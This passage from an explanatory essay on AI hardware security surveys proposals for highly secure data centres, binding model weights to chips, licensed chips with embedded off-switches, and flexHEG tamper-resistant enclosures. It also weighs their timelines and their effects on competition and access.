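Later proposals put such hardware inside a larger system. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme and lists hardware security first among its needs, ahead of software and staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns Security Level 5 into a standard for data centres that developers can update and that should slow their work as little as possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) designs whole facilities for running trained models. It divides them into zones and uses data diodes, links that physically let data pass in only one direction. A thief who defeats a chip's protection in such a building still has to get the weights out.

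Frontier developers also use a growing variety of chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If a developer binds the weights on one type of chip but not on another, a thief will target the unprotected chips. Binding frontier weights is therefore worthwhile only if it covers everywhere the model runs.

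### Licensing the chips themselves

Governments that want to control powerful AI may care more about chips than about any particular model. Binding makes a model's weights work only on listed chips, but those chips can run other models too, and binding wouldn't stop somebody from training a new model on a stolen chip. Under a licensing scheme, a chip can run any model but stops working unless somebody renews its licence. This wouldn't stop somebody from running stolen weights on a licensed chip.

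*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block carries out a simple but essential step, such as directing data left or right. It has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The signed number is the licence, and the block adds to its allowance after checking the signature. An old licence can't be reused because the block generates a different number for each request.

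A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie assumes that an attacker can't disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, since the transistors are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve, so his design doesn't depend on a sealed enclosure. He mainly has in mind a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and so can spend at most $100,000 on each. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

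Having thousands of blocks helps only if the attacker has to defeat them one at a time. A design flaw shared by all the blocks, or a stolen signing key, would let the attacker defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs and requiring several parties to sign. The idea is still only a proposal. He expects design and manufacture to take years, and replacing older chips to take even longer.

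Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are more ambitious. A separate processor would check that an accelerator's work complies with agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and an enclosure would protect both from tampering. To verify past use, the enclosure only has to show that somebody opened it, because inspectors can act on that later. To guarantee that future use complies, it has to disable the accelerator, for instance by sending a destructive voltage surge through the chip, before an attacker can bypass the rules. According to the same report, tamper resistance strong enough to do this against states probably doesn't exist yet.

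The estimated times also favour the modest version. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators could be ready in one to three years. Building flexHEG into new accelerators would take one to four years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the report's publication in April 2025, or between the end of 2028 and early 2033, although the report aims for large-scale deployment by 2027.

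The same hardware could eventually support both licensing and binding. Petrie suggests future licences that allow a chip to run only certain weights. FlexHEG could encrypt traffic between accelerators so that only a chosen set of them can read it. This would confine a training run to those chips and help protect checkpoints before deployment.

### Who would lose access?

Both approaches give chip makers more power. Only the manufacturer can add circuits to an accelerator or sign its firmware, and a developer who binds weights to one company's chips will find it harder to switch to a competitor. Petrie and Aarne answer that rules should change only if a minimum number of independent parties approve, for example four out of six, and that outsiders should be able to inspect the designs and compare them with randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting the checks in the network card, which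 other companies can build. These measures would limit what a manufacturer could do secretly or alone, but they wouldn't create more manufacturers, so the effect on competition would remain.

Users could also lose a model they depend on if the supplier withdrew the authorised hardware, went out of business or stopped renewing licences. In Petrie's scheme, every licensed chip would stop permanently if somebody destroyed all copies of the signing keys. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, and making licences last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop a data centre. Petrie and Aarne consider a basic mode that nobody can revoke, in which the chip keeps working at reduced speed, but nobody could repair a security flaw in that mode without the users' cooperation. For bound weights, a customer could insist that a third party hold a backup key, though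 any such key adds risk.

One objection to locks is that they exclude people without the authorised hardware. Clifford and colleagues reply that locking could also give people offline access to models that developers would otherwise not distribute. Which effect is larger depends on what the developer would do without a lock. A locked copy gives people more access than a model that exists only on a server, but less than published weights. Losing published weights would especially hurt researchers who study how a network works internally, because they need to read and change its weights, and good encryption prevents this even on an authorised chip.

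Binding can do nothing about weights that are already public, since anyone may have an unbound copy. Chip licensing could in principle restrict who runs them, but only on chips built with the off-switch. Older accelerators would remain useful for running public models long after they are too slow to train new frontier models.
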